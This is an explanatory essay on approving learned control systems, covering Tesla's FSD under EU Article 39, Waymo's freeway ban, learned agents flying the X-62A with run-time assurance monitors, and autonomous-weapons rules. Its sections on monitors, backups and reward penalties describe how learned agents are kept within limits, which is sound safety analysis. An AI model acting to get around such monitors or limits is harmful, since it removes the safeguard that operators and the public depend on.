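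Of the four standards, only ISO 26262 existed when Herzberg died, in an earlier edition, and none of the four quite fits a car like Uber's. The three ISO documents apply to systems in series-production vehicles, and UL 4600 is written for vehicles that no human supervises. The NTSB identified a closer match, the guidelines that SAE International published in 2015 for testing prototypes on public roads. These cover operator training and oversight but set no performance criteria for the software.

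## European approval of a driver-assistance system built as one network

Uber's log helped investigators because separate stages of the software passed named results to one another. Tesla has merged most such stages of its driver-assistance system into one network. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system for use in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. Tesla called it Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, until the autumn, when it changed the European name to Tesla Assisted Driving.

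The car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on many kinds of road, but it is not legally self-driving. RDW explains that drivers may take their hands off the wheel but remain responsible and must be able to take over immediately. Sensors check where the driver is looking and whether their hands are free. If the driver keeps ignoring warnings, the system switches off and stays unavailable for a while.

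### From planning code to one network

At a public presentation in 2022, Tesla's engineers described software that still worked in stages. Networks turned camera images into a model of lanes, vehicles and free space, and a planner generated possible paths and scored them. Some of the scoring was learned, but hand-written code checked the paths for collisions and uncomfortable acceleration.

Version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, changed this for city streets. Tesla's release notes described a single end-to-end network, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code. In the simplest form of this training, the network takes a clip as input and outputs steering and acceleration, and the loss measures how far these are from what the human driver did. If the driver braked at 2 m/s² and the network's output was 0.5 m/s², gradient descent adjusts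 the weights so that the network brakes harder in similar scenes. Nobody has to label the clip as containing a pedestrian. The network can also learn unwanted behavior, such as driving at 35 km/h where the limit is 30, if enough of the drivers did so.

Tesla has not disclosed how it selects the clips, how many weights the network has, or how much hand-written code still surrounds the network. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, wrote in 2025 that the network can also output a three-dimensional map of its surroundings and explanations in words. These outputs might help an investigator, but the steering need not depend on them. Findings about the American version may not apply in Europe, because RDW says the two versions are not comparable.

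### Why the existing rules did not fit

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises. In *ADAS L2 developments*, a presentation on 1 June 2026, RDW officials Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) explained why an end-to-end system may not meet all of the regulation's requirements. They said such a system "sometimes cannot practically be bound by specific limits" and that traditional tests suit it poorly because of "repeatability limitations".

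A rule against crossing solid lines is harder to guarantee in a trained network than in a written planner. In a written planner, an engineer can add a check that discards every path across such a line, and an inspector can find the check in the code. A network trained on human driving has probably been given examples of people edging over the line to pass a parked van. Its developers can remove those clips or penalise crossings during training, which makes crossings rarer but doesn't rule them out. Drivers in the Netherlands have already filmed FSD crossing solid lines, according to a letter to transport ministers from the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group (ETSC (2026)).

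Repeatability is hard to establish because ordinary track tests have few runs. No two runs give the cameras identical pixels, so the car can behave differently each time. A system that fails one run in ten has a 73 per cent chance of passing three in a row.

Ordinary code can enforce some limits on a driver-assistance system built as one network. The car measures its own speed, so code can cap it whatever the network outputs. A limit that depends on what is in the scene is much harder to enforce, because the code would need its own reliable way of detecting road markings, vehicles and cyclists.

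Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), describes the main exemptions. One allows drivers to use FSD with their hands off the wheel outside motorways, whereas existing rules allow hands-off assistance only on motorways. Another allows FSD to adapt its speed to other traffic when it cannot reliably determine the limit. Other exemptions are needed only because the rules assume separate functions, whereas FSD works as a single function.

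### What Article 39 asks for

Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's main law on approving vehicles, lets a manufacturer apply for type approval of new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The manufacturer must explain the conflict, describe the effects on safety and the environment, and present test results proving "at least an equivalent level of safety" to those rules. If the application meets these conditions, the authority must grant provisional approval. This at first covers only the authority's own country, though other member states may recognise it before the EU decides.

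From Gouweleeuw and Mostert's outline, the process looks like this:

1. RDW identifies which rules the technology conflicts with and what exemptions it needs.
2. It audits the manufacturer's safety management across the whole organisation.
3. It assesses the safety concept, the manufacturer's account of the hazards and how the design deals with them.
4. It checks the simulation tools, then tests the car on a track and on public roads. The outline includes a "driving behaviour exam".
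5. It reviews the safety concept again and decides whether to grant the approval with its exemptions.
6. It monitors the cars in use and assesses how software updates affect the exemptions.

Nothing in this list requires anyone to work out the rule inside the network. RDW judges the company's procedures and the car's behaviour, much as a driving examiner judges a learner without studying the learner's brain. But an examiner can assume that a learner who stops for one child will stop for another in a different coat, and RDW can't assume the same of a network.

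RDW's conclusion has become more cautious. In April, it said that close monitoring of the driver made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June, its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* described the system as "at least as safe" as the others, which is all that Article 39 requires.

### What 24 million kilometres can show

RDW reports more than 1,000 test runs of its own and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. The assessment took more than 18 months and also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD in Europe. RDW's testers can't have driven all of that distance, because covering it in 3,000 hours would require an average speed of 600 km/h. Tesla's test cars presumably drove most of it, and RDW says it checked their data for completeness and accuracy.

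Use of FSD grew quickly after the approval. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with it in the Netherlands, or about 600 kilometres per car, "without any relevant incidents".

Suppose some kind of event happens at a constant rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of seeing none in n kilometres is

e^(−λn)

The probability of seeing no events in n kilometres falls to 5 per cent when λn, the expected number of events, is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. So if no events occur in n kilometres, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/n per kilometre. For 24 million kilometres, the limit is one event per 8 million kilometres.

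How good that is depends on the event. Roughly 700 people die on Dutch roads each year, and motor vehicles there cover something like 140 billion kilometres, which makes about one death per 200 million kilometres. (Some of the dead are cyclists who fell without a car being involved, so the rate for cars is lower still.) At the average rate, one would expect only 0.12 deaths in 24 million kilometres. The table shows how likely it is that nobody would die over that distance if FSD were as dangerous as average traffic, or several times worse:

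| Death rate compared with the Dutch average | Expected deaths | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.12 | 89% |
| 5 times | 0.6 | 55% |
| 10 times | 1.2 | 30% |
| 25 times | 3.0 | 5% |

A system ten times as deadly as ordinary traffic would therefore have had a fair chance of producing the same clean record. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that FSD is no deadlier than average would take 600 million kilometres without a death, or more than four years at the pace of those first two months. If its true death rate were 20 per cent below average, it would need to drive about 11 billion kilometres to have an even chance of showing that it is less deadly than average.

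The same 24 million kilometres could be strong evidence about less serious events. American police record roughly one crash per 850,000 kilometres, which would mean about 28 crashes over that distance. Seeing none would be remarkable, and hard to believe, since other drivers must have hit some of those 40,000 cars from behind. RDW probably means something narrower by "relevant incidents", but it doesn't define the term in its explanation. The term could cover only crashes that FSD caused, or only crashes with injuries. Crossing a solid line apparently doesn't count, unless RDW disputes the films. Without a definition, nobody outside RDW can tell how strong this evidence is.

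The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but an update can change the network. And it measures the car and driver together, so crashes that drivers prevented by grabbing the wheel would not appear in the record.

### Comparing like with like

RDW compared the FSD test cars with recent Teslas that met European safety rules but had no FSD. This is a better comparison than one with all Dutch traffic, which includes old cars without automatic emergency braking, but the result still depends on the conditions in which people drove.

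The fleet-wide studies in *Article 39*, Tesla's own page of evidence, separate motorways from city streets, and driving with FSD from driving by hand. Tesla acknowledges that the studies do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situations, and that these factors could affect when drivers choose to switch FSD on.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in easy conditions there is one crash per million kilometres and in hard conditions there are five, whether the car or the person drives. People use FSD for 90 per cent easy kilometres and 10 per cent hard ones, but when they drive by hand the split is 60 to 40. The crash rates per million kilometres are then

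- FSD: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4
- by hand: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6

FSD appears to prevent 46 per cent of crashes, although it makes no difference. The asthma patients in the pneumonia records appeared to be at lower risk for a similar reason.

Other figures that Tesla gave to authorities were worse. In June 2026, Reuters reported that Tesla had sent its self-published safety statistics to RDW and Swedish regulators. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers whom Reuters consulted criticised the statistics (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). According to News18a, Tesla had compared FSD crashes that set off an airbag with a national rate that included minor crashes, and its own cars with an American fleet whose average age is over 12 years.

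Vincent Karremans, the Dutch infrastructure minister, refused to reopen the approval. He accepted that Tesla's claim was open to doubt but said it had played no part in RDW's assessment, according to Nieuws.nl's *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen* (2026). His statement answers the charge that Tesla misled RDW, but nobody else can check the assessment because RDW treats much of the material as commercially sensitive. Lambert's *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (2026) gave people more reason to want to check, describing emails in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000.

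### The driver as the main safeguard

Traficom calls the driver's monitoring and intervention the system's "primary means of risk management". So the approval depends on how well people supervise a car that rarely needs them to intervene. The operator in Tempe failed to supervise the car adequately.

Drivers also need time to take over. Traficom points out that they must first move their hands to the wheel, which may be turning, while still watching the traffic. At 100 km/h, the car covers 28 metres a second. Tesla warns in its manual that the car may make sudden, unexpected manoeuvres, so a driver may have to act before the system asks for help. Traficom's overall view of FSD is nonetheless positive. It reports that the system often makes safer decisions than a person and reacts faster in many situations.

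ETSC sent RDW nine questions six days after the approval. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asks for evidence that FSD improves safety beyond automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping, since the EU already requires these in new cars. It cites American research that found little evidence of any extra benefit from assisted driving. Article 39 requires less, but RDW raised the issue itself by stating that correct use of the system "makes a positive contribution to road safety". In its June explanation, RDW attributes the benefit to the support drivers get and gives no crash rates.

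ETSC also asked about two American investigations, one into FSD running red lights and the other into its failure to warn drivers when glare or something else degrades its cameras. RDW's general position is that the American and European versions differ. The faults therefore can't be assumed to exist in Europe, but the difference doesn't show that they are absent. The two versions could share training data, and RDW hasn't mentioned either fault in its public explanations.

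ETSC wanted to know how RDW had assessed overreliance among drivers over weeks and months of use. In March 2026, according to ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, the NTSB linked overreliance on assisted driving to two fatal American crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. BlueCruise also has an Article 39 approval in Europe, for hands-off driving on motorways. RDW points to strict monitoring of drivers and now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. Monthly reports could show whether drivers are becoming less attentive, if Tesla records attention as well as crashes.

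The hardest objection for RDW to answer is that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate a crash involving FSD, a gap outside RDW's control. ETSC (2026) reports that when a Swiss official asked at a meeting on 1 July who would analyse incidents in other countries, RDW replied that it would contact the authorities there and discuss the situation. ETSC argues that such crashes need the kind of inquiry aviation accidents get, because a fault in the software affects every car that runs it.

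### A written limit on a learned driver

The most heated argument was about speed. FSD's speed offset setting let drivers choose how far the car could exceed the detected speed limit, up to 50 per cent. The car didn't always drive that fast, because the network still adapted to the situation, but ETSC argued that the function broke UN and EU rules. Sweden and other Nordic countries also raised concerns, while Estonia approved the system because the driver remains responsible, according to Claims Journal (2026).

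Lambert (2026), in *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones*, reports that a Belgian safety group tested the car in Brussels and that it exceeded the limit in 55 per cent of the 30 km/h zones tested, averaging 44 km/h. An offset of 50 per cent above the 30 km/h limit would permit 45 km/h.

Tesla's reasons for the margin had some merit. As Traficom explains, the system sometimes misreads the limit, and the car could then travel too slowly for the road. Tesla also argued that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when everyone else is speeding. Traficom also worried that a network may perform badly in situations it hasn't trained on, a problem that applies to learned systems in particular. Driving at 45 km/h among parked cars in a 30 km/h zone could be such a situation if few drivers in the training clips did the same. The small braking network had the same weakness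 at 40 m/s, a speed outside its training examples.

On 3 November 2026, RDW announced that it had approved Tesla's request to cut the maximum offset from 50 to 10 per cent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The offset now also returns to zero whenever the car starts. Later that month, RDW approved further restrictions, including a requirement that drivers hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h (San Vicente, 2026, *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*).

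Tesla hasn't published how it applies the cap. The simplest way would be a line of ordinary code that takes the lower of two numbers, the speed the network outputs and 1.1 times the detected limit. Anyone can read such a rule and work out its effect. In a 30 km/h zone, the top speed falls from 45 to 33 km/h. Assuming hard braking and a half-second delay, the braking formula gives a stopping distance of 12 metres instead of 19.

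The rule still depends on the car detecting the speed limit correctly. If the car mistakes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h zone, the cap allows 55 km/h. If it mistakes an 80 km/h road for a 50 km/h one, the cap holds it to 55 km/h, where the old margin would have allowed 75 km/h. The smaller margin therefore reduces deliberate speeding but makes it more likely that a misread sign will leave the car holding up traffic until the driver steps in.

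### The vote scheduled for 15 December

EU member states decide on approval in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, where they vote on a proposal from the European Commission. Approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. After the committee had held two meetings without a vote, the Commission moved the next one from 1 December to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

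By 2 December, twelve states had recognised the Dutch approval, most recently Italy (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*). Germany had said it would vote in favour if Tesla renamed the system and capped the offset at 10 per cent (凤凰网, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*, 2026, a Chinese news report). Tesla has done both. France, one of the strongest critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote yes (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's population, so 65 per cent of the population is within reach but not certain.

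As of 5 December, the committee had not voted. The Commission was preparing a draft decision, but Jakobi quotes a letter in which it said that all the parties still considered technical changes necessary. If the committee rejects the proposal, the existing national approvals expire after six months. If it agrees, the Commission has to adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology, so the vote on one company's car will also affect what European law requires of end-to-end systems in general. Traficom expects the rule change to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the technology without an exemption.

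### The UN rules for cars without a driver

The UN rules for driverless vehicles, adopted on 24 June 2026, suit a system built as one network better than Regulation 171, because they are based on a safety case rather than a long list of prescribed manoeuvres. There is one regulation for countries that use type approval and a matching one for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

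The rules also require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and after approval the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report serious events. RDW took Tesla through much the same stages under Article 39, but that process served to justify exceptions from prescriptive rules.

Such a safety case might claim that the vehicle gives way to people who cross away from a crosswalk. The manufacturer could support this claim with simulated crossings at many speeds and angles, a smaller number of track tests, and recordings from real streets. The assessor can then ask whether the simulated people look real enough and whether any of them push bicycles. A network can pass this kind of review without readable rules, but someone has to think of including people who push bicycles, as someone at Uber needed to.

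FSD's approval depends on the driver as a safeguard, so a system without a driver needs stronger evidence. Mileage before approval can't provide that evidence, for the same reasons that apply to the 24 million kilometres. Authorities will have to allow driverless vehicles onto the road before anyone can measure how often they kill people, and be ready to restrict them afterwards.

On November 11, 2026, California barred the driverless cars of Waymo, a sister company of Google, from the state's freeways. Several of the cars had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides throughout the country for the second time that year. Its cars continued to run on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according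 to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

The same article reports Waymo's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles (about 435 million kilometres) up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is the company's own analysis, but it is based on far more events than Tesla's Dutch record. Suppose the human drivers would have had three injury crashes per million miles, or 810 in total. A reduction of 82 per cent leaves 146. Chance could easily change that number by 24 in either direction, so the true reduction would be between 79 and 85 per cent. Waymo's cars also had no human driver on hand to prevent crashes. Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion, because the American average would give only about three in 270 million miles.

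The ban is consistent with the 82 per cent figure. Closed freeways make up a tiny share of the miles, so cars could mishandle every one of them without noticeably changing the average. California could also act without a crash rate, since one car trying to drive around the police is enough to show that something is wrong. The state removed one type of road from the cars' operational design domain, which an authority can do without knowing what in the software led the cars into the closure.

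## Learned pilots on the X-62A fighter and the rules for military approval

Tesla's system in Europe relies mainly on a driver who can take over. Since December 2022, the US Air Force has let learned agents fly the X-62A fighter jet with a similar safeguard, a safety pilot in the cockpit. Separate software also takes control from the agent if the jet gets too close to a limit.

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California has flown for more than two decades. Its control software can make it handle like other aircraft, and a 2022 upgrade gave it enough computing power to run learned models.

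### From simulated opponents to a crewed F-16

Agents first flew the X-62A on 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. On these flights, the laboratory's own agents practised long-range combat, and agents from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, practised dogfighting (close-range combat). Both groups faced simulated opponents.

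DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports 21 flights for ACE between December 2022 and September 2023, so the two counts overlap. Over that period, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023, agents flew against a crewed F-16, progressing from defensive to offensive manoeuvres and then to nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a distance they would close in 1.1 seconds if that was their combined speed.

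The safety pilots could disengage the agent at any time. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the pilots had not needed to disengage the agent on any of the 21 flights, the true rate could be as high as 13 per cent of flights, with 95 per cent confidence.

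The Pentagon did not say who won the X-62A dogfights when it published its account of them in April 2024. In December 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He was describing a DARPA briefing and did not give scores or say whether the fights were real or simulated.

DARPA continued the combat manoeuvres in 2024. Aerospace America describes a later series of about six flights in which agents tried to dodge a simulated missile. The crew took off manually, chose an agent on a tablet and pressed "go". They took back control once the agent had evaded the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

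These flights tested how well agents manoeuvre, which is only part of air combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a US test pilot, notes that the X-62A work left out real sensors, uncooperative opponents and every mission except air-to-air combat. The agents therefore did not have to find an opponent or work out whose side it was on. *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes an upgrade that will let researchers test agents with live sensors, including an infrared one.

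### Why training alone can't guarantee a limit

The agents learned through reinforcement learning. They flew simulated fights, and training made the actions that earned more points more likely. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an agent for an earlier DARPA contest, held entirely in simulation. Its developers trained several policies for different parts of a dogfight, and the agent switched between them as the fight developed.

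Developers can subtract points for breaking a safety limit, but training may still teach an agent to risk it. Suppose a dive that gets the agent behind its opponent earns 10 points, going below the altitude floor loses 100, and staying level earns nothing. If the dive breaks the floor one time in 20, it earns 10 − 5 = 5 points on average, so training teaches the agent to dive. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers that average to −40 points, so training teaches the agent to avoid that dive. But a dive that breaks the floor only one time in 200 still earns 5 points on average. The higher penalty makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out. Engineers faced a similar trade-off when they set the penalties for ACAS X.

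The ACE team trained and tested its agents for compliance with flight limits, collision avoidance and combat training rules. The Pentagon said the team did this "in advance of formal verification methods". A formal proof would have had to cover the agent and the moving aircraft together, and every update to the agent would have required a new proof.

### A monitor and a verified backup

The Air Force could let these agents fly because it did not rely on them to keep the aircraft safe. According to The Air Current, the X-62A has a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The engineers left the safety trips unchanged when they upgraded the rest of the aircraft. Bill Gray, the school's chief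 test pilot, described the agents as "completely unproven robots" but rated every flight as no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

The general method is run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) divides the control system into a primary controller that needs no verification and a safety mechanism that engineers verify. In the simplest design, the safety mechanism consists of a monitor and a backup controller. The monitor lets the primary controller's commands through as long as the backup could still keep the aircraft safe, and switches to the backup just before it would be too late.

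Suppose an aircraft is descending towards an altitude floor that it must not cross. The braking formula, v·t + v²/(2a), gives the height that the backup needs to stop the descent. If the aircraft is descending at 100 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and a pull-up of 30 m/s², it loses 50 metres during the delay and about 167 metres during the pull-up. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup before the margin above the floor falls below about 217 metres. At 200 m/s, it must switch before the margin falls below about 767 metres.

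An aircraft 150 metres above the floor and descending at 100 m/s is still within the limit but can no longer avoid breaking it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that satisfy a limit from the smaller set from which the aircraft can keep satisfying it. The monitor has to keep the aircraft within the smaller set.

A real monitor needs more room than 217 metres. If it checks ten times a second, the aircraft can fall another 10 metres between checks. If the agent keeps pushing the nose down during the delay, accelerating the descent at 10 m/s², the 217 metres becomes 235. The formula also assumes steady vertical braking, whereas a real aircraft pulls up along an arc. In a vertical dive at constant speed, that arc takes twice the height the formula gives for the pull-up.

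The monitor can check safety without a formula by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state many times a second and testing whether the predicted path stays above the floor. Hobbs and colleagues recommend this for complicated aircraft, where engineers may not be able to calculate the whole safe set in advance. But small errors can grow as the prediction extends further ahead.

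The safety mechanism works the same way whatever the primary controller is, so engineers don't have to verify it again when the agent changes. An official at the Air Force Research Laboratory credited the safety trips with letting the team fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours.

The agent still has to be reasonably good. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance should add to people's confidence in the primary controller and can't fully replace it. Suppose the backup fails once in 10,000 uses. If an agent triggers it once in 1,000 hours, the two will fail together about once in 10 million hours. If a worse agent triggers it ten times an hour, they will fail together about once in 1,000 hours.

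### A written rule that pulls up the F-16

The best-known monitor of this kind in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which is used with human pilots. US Air Force F-16s have had it since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The pilot can override it.

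In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The average rate of descent was more than 270 m/s, for which the simple formula requires at least 1,350 metres, or about 4,400 feet.

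Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both counts are probably out of date, but they are still strong evidence that the rule works, since an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. They don't show how often it failed to prevent a crash. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Such crashes account for three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Navy will begin installing the system on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

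Auto GCAS waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. With a much larger margin, it would keep interrupting them, and they might switch it off. The system depends on satellite positioning and its terrain map, so it won't react to a radio mast that is missing from the map.

### Sharing control near the limit

A sudden switch to a backup can ruin a manoeuvre that was only slightly too aggressive. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

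command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The software predicts the path the aircraft would follow under the backup manoeuvre, a level turn, and finds the smallest margin, h, along it. It then sets λ to e^(−βh), where β is a constant the engineers choose. As the aircraft approaches the limit, λ rises from close to 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where the backup does.

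For example, suppose β makes λ halve with every 100 metres of margin. The pilot is steering towards the floor and commands 0.5 g, while the backup commands 3 g. With a margin of 300 metres, λ is 0.125 and the aircraft receives a command of 0.8 g. This is less than the 1 g needed for level flight, so its path still curves downward. At 100 metres the command is 1.75 g, which pulls the nose up, and at zero it is 3 g.

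In five flights, the researchers told a human pilot to try to break limits on altitude, g-force and position. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between the two limits. Guardrails completed all 14 test points, but the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, and the aircraft bounced up and down while the pilot tried to descend below the lower altitude limit. Singletary and colleagues attribute the excess g-force to their simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. The model treats the F-16 as a single point and ignores wind, so their mathematical guarantee strictly applies only to the model.

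No learned agent flew in these tests. A pilot who is trying to break the rules is a reasonable substitute, because the software does the same calculation wherever the command comes from. But an agent might produce rapid combinations of commands that no person would try.

### Why target selection is harder to monitor

Altitude is easy to monitor because a trusted sensor can measure it without the agent's help, and because the aircraft can nearly always level off. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends run-time safeguards for learned systems because realistic ones cannot yet be completely verified. But such safeguards require a hazard that someone can define, a way to detect it, and a safe alternative action.

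Choosing a target may offer none of these. A system cannot directly measure whether a vehicle is a school bus, so the only practical check may be another classifier. The two classifiers could then make the same mistake, just as two networks might both misread a faded runway sign. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tries to extend the monitor-and-backup design to perception, and warns that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to faults that learned components share.

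Holding fire is often safe, particularly against a parked vehicle. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought a missile would hit them within a minute, so waiting seemed dangerous.

Some rules about weapons are easier to enforce. A monitor can block a shot outside a permitted area, or one that would pass too close to a friendly aircraft, if it has complete and accurate position data. The ACE team tested its agents on rules like these. Such a monitor can't determine whether an aircraft inside the permitted area is an enemy.

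### Drones that fly with fighters

Kendall said the success of ACE contributed to the decision to go ahead with collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. By June 2026, General Atomics was moving one of them, the FQ-42A, into production for the Air Force. Anduril, its competitor, has flown the YFQ-44A carrying an unarmed air-to-air missile.

The tasks Anduril has demonstrated are much simpler than dogfighting. The Aviationist (2026) lists taking off, patrolling along pre-set waypoints, returning to base and landing, all of which conventional software can do. According to a statement on MilitarySpot, the Air Force has put a common software architecture on several aircraft so that it can update tactics across the fleet quickly. A monitor that stays the same is more valuable when the rest of the software is updated often.

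These aircraft have no safety pilot on board. Thomas (2024) describes the precautions for testing a learned agent on another uncrewed aircraft. Software keeps the agent's commands between fixed minimum and maximum values and disables the agent if the aircraft exceeds its speed or altitude limits. A remote pilot can also switch the agent off at any time. In a war, an enemy might jam the remote pilot's radio link, so the automatic limits would matter more.

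### Who approves a weapon that selects targets

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The version issued in January 2023 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve every shot.

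Unless an exemption applies, senior officials have to approve such a weapon twice. The Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide before formal development. The same officials decide again before the weapon enters service, but with the head of acquisition in place of the head of research. The directive requires realistic testing, and the weapon must stop or ask an operator if it can't complete an attack within the intended time and area, which are limits a monitor could check.

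A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. A collaborative combat aircraft could therefore avoid the review if a fighter pilot chose each of its targets, even if a network did all the flying. The pilot's choice would be a weaker safeguard if the pilot had only seconds to make it. Kendall argued in 2023 that "if a human being is in the loop, you will lose", because AI reacts so much faster. If he is right, commanders will be under pressure to let the aircraft select targets without a pilot's decision.

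Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls for an update of the definitions, on the grounds that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Changes reported in 2026 have mostly concerned speed and organisation:

- In June, President Trump directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*.
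- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems, according to Williams (2026), in *Under new management*.
- Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo set deadlines for it two months afterwards, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Whether an aircraft is safe to fly is a separate decision. Each US service certifies its own aircraft using criteria from the handbook MIL-HDBK-516, which defines airworthiness as the ability of a particular aircraft configuration to take off, fly and land safely within approved limits. The criteria cover software and the safe carriage of weapons, so an altitude monitor would be relevant evidence, but an aircraft that meets all of them can still attack the wrong target.

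In Britain, Defence Standard 00-56 requires contractors to manage safety and supply a safety case, much as the new UN rules require for driverless cars. The Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI, in November 2024. The policy covers AI throughout the department, including non-weapon software, and makes named senior officers responsible for it. Neither document requires learned rules to be readable by humans.

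The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Member states therefore set their own rules for a learned targeting system, although the Act would apply if a police force later used the same software. EASA's proposed limit of level C for learned components in civil aviation doesn't bind air forces either.

Software that only recommends targets also seems to fall outside the American senior review, because a person still decides whether to attack. In the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, Palantir's Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials attributed the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on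 AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). If outdated intelligence was the cause, the aircraft and weapons could have worked as approved, because neither an airworthiness certificate nor a weapons review covers whether the information about a building is current.
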